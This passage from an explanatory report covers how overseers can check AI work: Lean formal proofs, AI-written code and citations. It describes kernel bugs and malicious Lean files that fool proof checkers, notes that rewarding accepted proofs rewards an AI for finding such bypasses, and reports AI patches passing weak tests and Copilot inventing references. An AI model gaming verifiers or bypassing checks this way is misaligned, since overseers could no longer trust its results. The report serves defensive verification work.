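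OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It had posted Lean code with the papers, and some of that code was apparently unfinished. But an overseer who counted every paper with Lean code as verified would have been wrong about roughly one in eight of these theorems.

For the rest, nobody had systematically compared the statements by mid-November, though the Xena post gives no reason to expect failures. However, seven specialists in formal proof, including Avigad and Buzzard, write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that many of the written and formal versions differ in subtle or significant ways.

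None of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had Lean code. This is consistent with formal checking catching sign errors, but three papers withdrawn because of a single error are too few to compare manuscripts with and without Lean code.

A smaller test had a similar result. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an AI-written website's self-check, which applied Xena's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. AI agents found these mismatches by comparing each sentence with the corresponding Lean code, so a model can help with this step, but nobody measured how many mismatches the agents missed.

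### Compiling the code

The reviewer should compile the code or ask someone with a powerful enough computer to do it. A small project needs only an ordinary machine. When Anthropic asked the author of the Xena post to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which compiled it.

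He also ran the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, because Lean code can do anything a normal program can, including deleting files.

Whether a correct proof compiles can depend on which release of Lean the reviewer uses. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest release, although nothing was wrong with the mathematics. Authors can help reviewers avoid this problem by naming the release they used.

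### Finding hidden assumptions

Lean code can compile without proving the theorem. Lean users write `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof, and they can declare any statement an *axiom*, an assumption that needs no proof. An axiom can therefore assume the result to be proved, as did the "Quoted Theorem" that ChatGPT invented in First Proof, which was essentially the problem itself.

The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, lists everything the proof assumes, including assumptions in other files. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to read the result:

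| Output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` | Lean's three standard axioms, which are harmless |
| `sorryAx` | Part of the proof is missing |
| `Lean.trustCompiler` | The proof relies on a calculation by compiled code, which the kernel did not check |
| Any other axiom | The theorem holds only if this assumption does |

Newer releases of Lean replace `Lean.trustCompiler` with a separate axiom for each such calculation.

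An extra axiom may legitimately stand in for an important earlier theorem that is too hard to formalise. But Rute (2025) said in a discussion among Lean users that each extra axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

This command is enough for a proof by an honest author. Lean's developers recommend a stronger check for code that might be malicious, including any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed. Lean lets users extend the language, so a malicious file can change how Lean interprets a statement or add a theorem that the kernel hasn't checked.

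The stronger check uses a tool called comparator. The reviewer first writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and has the kernel check it again outside the sandbox. It also confirms that the submitted theorem matches the trusted statement and uses only permitted axioms. The reviewer can also have a second kernel check the proof. Comparator can't verify that the trusted statement is correct, so the reviewer still has to get its definitions right.

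### The kernel bug of July 2026

A bug in the kernel could defeat all of these checks, and someone found one in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry` and that Lean accepted.

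The proof was invalid. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, describes the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. When the kernel processed certain complex data types, it built a simplified copy of the type and checked the copy. The copy left out any parameter that the type never used, so the kernel never checked that parameter. Someone could put a nonsensical expression in such a parameter and derive a contradiction, and in Lean's logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

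Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour and released a corrected version that day.

*Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that the bug worked even against comparator. The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independently written kernel, because nanoda had a different bug. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug about a week earlier, but an older version checked the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

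A person is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, because Lean's normal interface rejects the faulty expression. A proof has to bypass the interface and send the data type straight to the kernel. But developers who reward an AI system for getting proofs accepted also reward it for finding such a bypass, so the fourth question matters more for AI-generated code than for a mathematician's own work.

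Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that Lean's kernel does too much, and says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Paulson, who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, acknowledges that it has had bugs too. De Moura partly answers him in his account, published two days later. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system to search Lean's kernel for further bugs, and nanoda, a second kernel, caught every bug the search found.

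Kernels can still share errors. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the July bug because its author had copied that part of the official kernel's design. The Lean Language Reference records that Lean's developers later fixed another bug, which had caused both the official kernel and nanoda to accept a false proof.

Since release 4.35.0, in October, Lean has included four additional kernels, and the command `lake check --paranoid` checks a project with all of them as well as the official one. One of the four, con-leche, has a formal proof that its checking method can never accept a contradiction (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The assurance is partly circular because the official kernel checked that proof, and bugs in con-leche's compiler could still cause errors. To guard against compiler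 bugs, the developers also made a version in a different programming language.

### Errors in the written proof

Even if all four questions have satisfactory answers, the written proof may be wrong. Lean checks only the formal proof, and an AI system that translates a paper into Lean can repair or replace the paper's arguments.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof of a true statement, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. ChatGPT found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was right.

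The Lean version of a research proof can also prove something different from the paper. OpenAI published a proof, with a Lean version, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls the derivatives of a function up to order m using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues found another estimate for which the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

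They accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But anyone who wants to use one of the paper's lemmas has to check that lemma separately.

The researchers also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text, so no translator can be perfect on all of them. The proof doesn't show how often a good translator makes mistakes on ordinary papers.

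An overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the formal proof and ignore the paper, but someone still needs to read the paper if the overseer wants to learn the method or reward a model for a clear and correct explanation.

### Errors in published human proofs

Formal checking has also revealed how many errors human referees let through. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directing dozens of AI agents produced the formal version in 24 days.

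The work exposed many problems in the published proofs, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. But in 34 places Axiom had to resolve a notable departure from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in a published argument for the theorem and took another route. Cook (2026) says outright in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

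These numbers show that errors can survive for decades in work that specialists have read and relied on. They also show that a proof can contain many errors and still have a true conclusion, as with the OpenAI preprints whose main results held up after correction. We can't calculate a miss rate from these numbers, because nobody knows how many errors the original referees caught.

Xena's first question is hard to answer for Axiom's own theorem. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, including those of all 26 *sporadic groups*, which fit no general pattern. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

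There is some logic to this, because if the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, just as the faulty definition of a prime did, so someone still has to read the definitions to rule that out.

### What formalisation costs and what it can't reach

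Individuals can now afford to formalise a single paper. Taylor writes that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use it to verify their own results in Lean, and links to instructions. Mathematicians who verify their own papers are also well placed to compare the formal statement with the one they intended.

Large projects need far more code than the texts they formalise.

| Project | Written source | Lean code |
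|---|---|---|
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom) | About 15,000 pages | 43.1 million lines |
| Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry (Axiom) | About 7,500 pages | 16 million lines |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | Not given | 13 million lines |

That is 2,000 to 3,000 lines of Lean for each page of the first two. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents the second as a library for others to build on. But the largest projects are hard to check independently. Con-leche can check all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, yet de Moura writes that the present way of running additional kernels doesn't scale to projects of tens of millions of lines. The largest AI-written proofs may therefore get the fewest independent checks.

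Avigad and colleagues doubt that this much code is worth having when nobody can use it. A team formalising results on sphere packing found it easier to throw away a company's AI-generated code and start again than to clean it up. The seven specialists also think that Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem, a theorem nobody seriously doubted, probably has little lasting value. One of them is continuing with his own formal proof. They do think the Lean code mattered for the Navier–Stokes result, because the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. Code that compiles is still useful to an overseer deciding whether to believe a new theorem, even if the code is ugly.

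Formal proof can be used only for claims that someone can state exactly. Some areas of mathematics, such as the one around the Hodge conjecture, still lack the basic formal definitions. Software can be formally verified if someone can specify exactly what the program should do, but experiments, surveys and historical claims cannot.

Lean could check only part of the trial memo. Given the required power, the usual normal approximation and a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, it could verify that the trial needs 63 patients per group. It could not verify that patients' readings have that standard deviation, or that the 2019 study exists. And if the AI system chose the statement to prove, it could submit a valid formal proof that 2 × 7.84 × 2 is less than 32, which is true but does not establish the sample size.

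## Checking code

Few programs come with a machine-checked proof, so people mostly trust code because it runs and passes some tests. But in three audits from 2025 and 2026, about 11% to 26% of AI-written changes that had passed their tests were wrong. Running the code is still the right place to start, because graders who only read it often misjudge it.

### How working code can be wrong

Many errors appear only in *boundary cases*, inputs at the edge of what a program should handle. For example, when the trial memo's script calculates how many patients per group are needed to detect a difference of 50 mmHg, it prints 1. A trial with one patient per group can't measure how much patients within a group differ.

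*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) gives a real example. An AI agent had to change Django, a web framework, so that one kind of database query would reject any value except True and False. Its *patch* (a proposed change to existing code) edited the right lines and included a new test, but it checked whether the value was in the pair `(True, False)`. Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the number 1 still got through.

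Code can also correctly implement the wrong specification. The memo's script prints 50, the correct sample size for a one-sided test. Even a script that printed 63 would assume that every patient finishes the trial. If 10% drop out, the hospital has to enroll 70 per group, and no test of the code will reveal this unless the specification includes dropouts.

Bad data usually causes no error message. Suppose a script estimated the standard deviation of blood pressure from a file of old readings, and someone had typed 0 wherever a reading was missing. If the real readings averaged 140 mmHg and 2% were missing, the estimate would be 22 mmHg instead of 10, and the correct formula would give about 300 patients per group instead of 63. Printing the lowest and highest readings would expose the problem, since no living patient has a blood pressure of 0.

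Models sometimes import a software package that doesn't exist. Usually the program then fails to start, which is harmless. But anyone can register an unused name in a public package library, so an attacker can guess which names models will invent and upload malicious code under one of them. The program may then run normally despite containing the malicious code. Before installing an unfamiliar package, a reviewer should look it up in the official library and check its age, its maintainers and whether its source code is public.

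Finally, tests can repeat the author's mistake. If someone runs the memo's script, sees 50, and writes a test that expects 50, the test will pass whether or not 50 is correct.

### Running the code and comparing it with the text

The first check is to run the code in a sandbox, on a clean machine, with the inputs given in the document. The second is to compare the output with the text. For the memo, the two checks together take about a minute. The script prints 50 and the text gives 32, so at least one is wrong.

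*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight models could tell if code was correct without running it. The models were given a description of a function and a candidate version of it. People wrote some of the 2,686 candidates, and the models wrote the rest. The researchers then checked the models' answers by running each problem's tests. Even the best grader, GPT-4-turbo, did poorly.

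| GPT-4-turbo's errors | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong functions it accepted (miss rate) | 50% | 35% |
| Correct functions it rejected (false alarm rate) | 28% | 54% |

GPT-4-turbo accepted 46% of the correct Python functions and 35% of the wrong ones, so its approval was very weak evidence that the code was correct. Current models read code far better than this older one, but newer research still gives reason not to judge code by reading alone. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on three sets of programming problems and found that they often rejected correct code, especially when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. They accepted wrong code less often, but some models did so at a rate the researchers call non-negligible.

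Graders who only read a patch are especially likely to miss omissions, because a patch shows what changed and not what is missing. Guo and colleagues studied 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems in Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the projects' own tests, and 76 of the failures left out some required behaviour. In a small trial set, Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine patches with omissions when it saw only the patch, and GPT-4.1 caught 27% of defects. Giving the models the agent's full record of its work didn't reliably help.

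The researchers then showed six model reviewers the results of the official tests. Five caught more defects and raised fewer false alarms, and two classified all 122 remaining attempts correctly. The same tests defined which attempts were correct, so these results are less impressive than they sound, but they do show that even a weak reviewer can use a decisive result when given one.

### Writing tests from the specification

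The third check is to write tests from the specification without looking at the code. The simulation that exposed the memo's wrong formula is such a test, because its few lines of code depend only on the trial's requirements.

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import ttest_ind

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)

def power(n, sigma=10, delta=5, runs=10_000):
    placebo = rng.normal(0, sigma, (runs, n))
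    drug = rng.normal(-delta, sigma, (runs, n))
    return (ttest_ind(placebo, drug, axis=1).pvalue < 0.05).mean()

for n in (32, 50, 63):
    print(n, power(n))
```

As before, neither the 32 patients in the text nor the 50 from the script gives 80% power. The simulation runs the statistical test with a widely used library and contains neither 1.645 nor 1.96, so it can't repeat the memo's wrong constant.

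The usual formula, which is an approximation, gives 63 patients per group, but an exact calculation gives a power of 79.5% with 63 and 80.1% with 64. A strict check for "at least 80%" would reject the textbook answer. Whoever writes the check has to decide whether half a percentage point matters, and 10,000 simulated trials are too few to measure a gap that small reliably.

Tests written by an AI model detect fewer faults when the model has already seen the faulty code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs for three standard sets of Python problems and kept only the programs that gave wrong answers. Tests that the models wrote before any code existed detected 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference. Both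 figures are low partly because the researchers chose subtle faults. They dropped any program that failed more than half of the reference tests and kept the hardest remaining one for each problem.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found the same problem in real software. They gave 11 models code containing 233 bugs from open-source Java projects, and counted the tests that treated a bug as correct behavior, passing on the faulty code but failing on the corrected version. In one case, a function was supposed to compare two pieces of text but returned "false" if the program stored them in different formats. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring the answer "false".

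The remedy was to have a model describe what the function should do, then generate tests from that description. In the example, this produced a test that exposed the bug. The second prompt had to leave out the code, because adding a description next to the faulty code did not help much. On correct code, the method raised about as many false alarms as before, so an overseer can use it without knowing whether the code has a bug. But a model can still misunderstand a function's purpose when inferring it from faulty code, so a description from the person who wanted the function is safer.

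AI-written tests miss many faults even when the models are given good instructions. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models a written specification and inputs known to trigger each fault, but their tests detected at most about 30% of the faults. Since the models already had the right inputs, much of the difficulty must lie in working out the expected outputs. Reviewers of AI-written tests should therefore spend most of their time checking those outputs.

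For a bug fix, running each new test on the old code also helps. A test of the missing behaviour should fail before the fix and pass afterwards. Guo and colleagues kept only generated tests that failed on the old code, and combined them with automatic error checks and a model reviewer. The combination caught 76% of GPT-5.4's defective patches in one set, but rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. Most of the false alarms came from cases that the tests had not settled and the model reviewer had to decide.

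### Random inputs and deliberate mistakes

A test with one input checks one answer. *Property-based testing*, the fourth check, instead states a rule that should hold for every input and tries it on hundreds of random ones. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for any of them. Several rules apply to a sample-size function:

- Swapping a difference of 5 for −5 should not change the result.
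- Multiplying σ and δ by the same number should not change it either.
- A larger difference should never require more patients.

The formula in the memo's text breaks the first rule, because without the square it gives −31 patients for a difference of −5. A negative difference could easily come up, since a blood-pressure drug is supposed to lower the reading. The script satisfies all three rules even though its wrong constant makes every answer about 21% too small, because none of the rules depends on the overall size of the answer. A stronger rule would require simulated power to be near 80% for any σ and δ, and the script would break it almost every time.

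The fifth check is *mutation testing*, which shows what the tests fail to cover. Someone makes small deliberate changes to the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and reruns the tests. If they still pass, they do not check whatever the change affected. Suppose the memo came with tests of the three rules above. Changing 1.645 in the script to the correct value, 1.96, would leave all of them passing, so a reviewer would learn that none of them checks the constant.

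Mutation testing measures whether tests fail when the code changes, not whether the results they expect are correct. A test that expects exactly 50 would score very well even if 50 is wrong, because it would fail as soon as anyone changed the constant.

A more common measure of tests is *coverage*, the share of the code's lines that run during testing. It is easy to calculate but less informative, since a single run of the memo's script covers every line. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when models wrote tests from faulty code, coverage was only weakly related to how many bugs the tests found.

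*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 500 programming tasks that already had tests. GPT-5 wrote extra tests, and the researchers counted the tasks in which at least one AI-written solution that had previously passed now failed. The first set of extra tests produced 190 such tasks. Adding tests for lines of code that the tests had not yet run raised the number to 198. GPT-5 then invented plausible wrong solutions that passed every test so far and wrote tests to reject them, which raised the number to 251.

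### Proving key properties

The last check, which takes the most work, is a formal proof that the program behaves as specified for every possible input. For the memo, the proof could show that for all positive σ and δ, the function returns the smallest whole number n for which δ is at least (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n). An attempt to prove this of the memo's script would fail at the constant, which is wrong.

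A simulation is enough for a ten-line script that one team will use once. A proof is worth the effort when a failure would do serious damage, many people depend on the code, and the property is short enough to read. Two such properties are that a program never reads memory it shouldn't and that a user without permission can never open a patient's file. The proof can also be supplied with the program. Guo and colleagues point to *proof-carrying code*, an idea from the 1990s in which an untrusted author supplies a proof that the recipient's computer checks before running the program. As with a Lean proof, the recipient doesn't have to trust the author.

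Asking a model whether the property holds is a poor substitute. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models judged whether programs had properties of this kind. Of 1,217 wrong answers, 1,069 were misses and 148 were false alarms. These counts show which way the models tended to err, but they don't give a miss rate. When models missed a memory error, they had usually traced normal use of the program without considering hostile inputs.

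### What passing tests shows

A program that passes a test has given an acceptable output for one input. The tests determine how much more a reader can conclude. Crupi and colleagues ran their benchmark's tests on functions that did nothing or returned a fixed dummy value, and such a function passed for 26 of 210 Java problems.

Researchers noticed years ago that standard tests were too weak. In 2023, EvalPlus added 80 times as many tests to two sets of short programming exercises. Recent audits have looked at larger tasks, mostly from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives the report and the project's code. Its patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests that the developers wrote for their own fix. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that people screened for quality.

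Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three AI tools that had passed SWE-bench's tests. SWE-bench had run only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all of the projects' tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They also had a model write tests to find differences between each AI patch and the developers' fix, and for 29.6% of the patches it wrote a test on which the two gave different results.

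A different result isn't always wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. According to a recount in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), they judged 22 wrong, four correct and 51 uncertain. From this they estimated that 11% of all 877 passing patches were wrong, counting the uncertain patches as correct. Counting them as wrong would raise the estimate to about 31%.

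Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, and their stronger tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. In one task, a program had to pass a password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if the password were a number. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes.

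These percentages are shares of accepted work, but the study also allows a rough estimate of the miss rate, the share of wrong patches that the original tests accepted. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the stronger tests. If the stronger tests were right and every patch that failed the original tests was wrong, 37.8% of the agent's patches were wrong and the original tests missed 16.6 percentage points of them, a miss rate of about 44%. Professional developers wrote the original tests, but to confirm one particular fix, not to distinguish all possible right fixes from wrong ones.

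The highest figure comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which audited SWE-Gym, a similar collection used to train agents. A small model had produced 1,854 different passing patches. The researchers counted a patch as wrong only if two AI models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this rule 26.1% were wrong, and another 37.3% were undetermined. When two of the researchers rechecked 15 of the supposedly wrong patches, one agreed on ten and the other on 12, so the verdicts are not perfect. But the rule also misses patches that break nothing but fix only part of the problem.

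Tests also sometimes reject correct code. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that would reject some correct fixes, for example because it used an internal function that the problem report never mentions. Among tasks that the small model never solved, 74% had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. An overseer might easily have assumed that the model failed because the tasks were hard. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes similar faults in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had recommended. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, some because their tests were too strict and others because they were too weak, and withdrew its recommendation.

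Strengthening tests can make them reject more correct solutions. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, their new tests required details specific to the developers' own solution, and they had to correct those tests by hand. Anyone who adds tests should try them on several correct solutions as well as on wrong ones.

Both kinds of error can matter in training, where passing the tests earns the reward. Zhang and colleagues dropped most of the tasks with unfair tests and repaired others by adding the missing requirement to the problem report. A model trained on the resulting set solved 2.4 percentage points more tasks on one benchmark and 2.7 more on another than a model trained on the original tasks. Extra tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference, possibly because the other three-quarters still earned the reward.

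Code can also be correct but unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them into the project. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI. They also rejected 32% of the developers' original patches, which the projects had already merged, and METR adjusted its results for this.

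Some rejections concerned style, while others were for patches that did not solve the problem or that broke other code, so "half" is not an error rate. The agents also had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The newest agent dates from late 2025. METR concludes that benchmark scores overstate how useful such agents are without further feedback, but does not conclude that the agents are incapable of better work.

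### AI code reviewers

Companies now use AI systems to review code before people merge it. Two benchmarks from late 2026 measure how many known bugs these systems find, and their results are very different.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes to 98 open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. An agent reviewed each change. It could explore the whole project and run code, but was not told that there was a bug. The table shows how often its first five comments included the bug.

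| Model | Bugs that people caught before merging | Bugs that people caught only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall, at about three dollars per review. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%, and models newer than Opus 5 may do better. The second column matters most because it covers only bugs that human reviewers had missed. If people and the best agent had both reviewed every change, together they would have caught about 82% of the bugs.

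The agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. On two private company projects, where more bugs required knowledge of the rest of the code, results fell by up to 25.5%. Some agents also relied on misleading comments in the code. The agents could run programs but mostly read code. Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps. A prompt that encouraged more exploration improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more.

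In *CR-Bench-v2* by Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), the best systems found only about a third of 174 known bugs. The systems used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and in the simplest set-up the model saw only the changed lines. The two benchmarks also used different bugs, so the gap between their results is weak evidence for any single cause.

Neither benchmark measures a false alarm rate. Yang and colleagues know of one bug per change, but Claude Opus 5 made about six comments on each, and nobody established how many of the other comments were right. Pereira and colleagues come closer by reporting the share of comments that model judges considered useful, though this includes suggestions about style. Google's Gemini Code Assist scored 78% on usefulness but found only 8.1% of the known bugs, so a team that judged it by the quality of its comments would have thought it a good reviewer.

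OpenAI deliberately accepts some misses to avoid false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that the company built into Codex, its coding agent. They argue that developers stop using a tool that wastes their time, and a tool that nobody uses catches nothing. By their reasoning, a comment is worth showing only if this quantity is positive:

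P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm disrupts concentration for another five minutes. Then a comment is worth showing if it has at least a 23% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save 100 hours, a chance of one in 400 is enough. The argument for precision therefore holds for routine code, but is much weaker for a script that sets the size of a clinical trial. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. When it uses automatic checks to train models, it prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms.

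Trębacz and colleagues also found that a reviewer that could see the whole project and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changes. Developers changed their code in response to 53% of its comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written by Codex. These rates are only a rough guide to precision, because a developer can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

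Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, so they could make the same mistakes. OpenAI takes the similar response rates as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on Codex's code as on people's. But when OpenAI limited the reviewer's thinking time, the reviewer's ability to find bugs fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test used only bugs that people had already identified, so it can't measure how many mistakes both the model and people missed.

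## Checking citations

Checking a citation means confirming that the source exists, that details such as its authors, title and year are right, and that it supports the claim that cites it. For most academic papers, software can check within seconds whether the source exists, and it can help check the details. Checking whether the source supports the claim usually means reading part of it. The largest audits of 2026 mainly counted sources that do not exist, which are the easiest failures to detect but perhaps not the most common.

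### Finding the source

The quickest test is to look up the reference's identifier. Most recent journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, also gives each article a number. If either identifier leads nowhere or to a different article, something is wrong with the citation. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) described a materials science paper with at least nine references that appear to be invented. Their DOIs look normal but lead nowhere, and one reference lists "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors.

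Many genuine sources, including old articles, books and government reports, have no identifier, so the next step is to search for the exact title. Crossref, which registers DOIs, and the large research catalogues OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are free to search. Google Scholar covers more, but it also lists works found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. A reviewer should therefore open the source itself, or the publisher's page for it, rather than rely on the search result.

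If a search finds nothing, the source may still exist in a journal that the databases don't cover. The journal's own table of contents can show whether it does. A reviewer of the trial memo would search for the title of the 2019 cohort study, find nothing, and then look up the volume on the journal's website. The reviewer would find either a different article on the cited pages or no such pages in the volume. This check takes a few minutes and shows that the study doesn't exist.

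The reviewer should then look for the best evidence on patients like those in the trial and use whatever standard deviation it gives, rather than ask the AI system for a real paper that gives 10 mmHg. With so many blood-pressure studies, one probably reports 10 mmHg for some group of patients, and the memo would then have a genuine citation for a number that nobody had a good reason to choose. If the best evidence gave 16 mmHg, the correct formula would require 161 patients per group instead of 63.

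### Matching the details

Databases rarely contain a reference exactly as an author typed it, so software has to decide how close a match is close enough. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, compared 69,557 references from ten language models with the records in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, using a score out of 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

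Each of the three parts runs from 0 to 1. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A score of 80 or more counts as a confirmed match, 65 to 79 as a probable one, and anything lower as invented. The examples below assume that a wrong author list or year scores zero.

| Reference compared with the closest real paper | Score | Classification |
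|---|---|---|
| Same title and authors, wrong year | 80 | Confirmed |
| Same title and year, wrong authors | 80 | Confirmed |
| Same authors and year, title similarity of one half | 70 | Probable |
| Same title, wrong authors and year | 60 | Invented |

A checker that gives each citation a single score doesn't separate whether the paper exists from whether its details are correct. It can confirm a reference that credits the wrong people and reject a real paper because two details are wrong. It can also give a fairly high score to an invented title listed with a real paper's authors and year, if the subjects are similar. This is a realistic danger because models often attach real researchers' names to titles that don't exist. A checker that reports separately on the title, authors and year avoids the problem.

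Naser tested the score by having GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 225 of the references. The model judged all 75 confirmed matches and 71 of the 75 probable ones to be real. It also found 8 of the 75 references classified as invented based on the score, so an overseer should not reject a reference on a low score alone.

Wrong details are also a weak sign of AI use, because people have always made such mistakes. About a quarter of the references in medical journal articles contained an error, according to systematic reviews cited by Topaz and colleagues, who audited biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports this figure in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

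An AI tool can also turn correct details into wrong ones. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that two researchers in Israel published in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in September 2025. The researchers had a list of PubMed numbers and asked Microsoft Copilot to turn them into formatted references. Copilot produced invented references, which the researchers submitted without checking. Most of the dozen or so references in the article could not be found in public databases. *PNAS* retracted the commentary on July 6, 2026, because of the references and a figure that the researchers had made with generative AI, against the journal's rules.

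Ordinary reference-management software can turn PubMed numbers into references without a language model. It retrieves the record for each number and copies the details, so it can't make up a title. Clicking on a few of the results could also have exposed the errors.

Checking once may not be enough either. In 林's Chinese newspaper interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026), Topaz recalled using a chatbot to polish his commentary. He knew that chatbots invent references and checked all of his, but a journal editor still found a fake one that the chatbot had added. The safest time to check references is after the last AI edit.

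### False alarms among 97 million references

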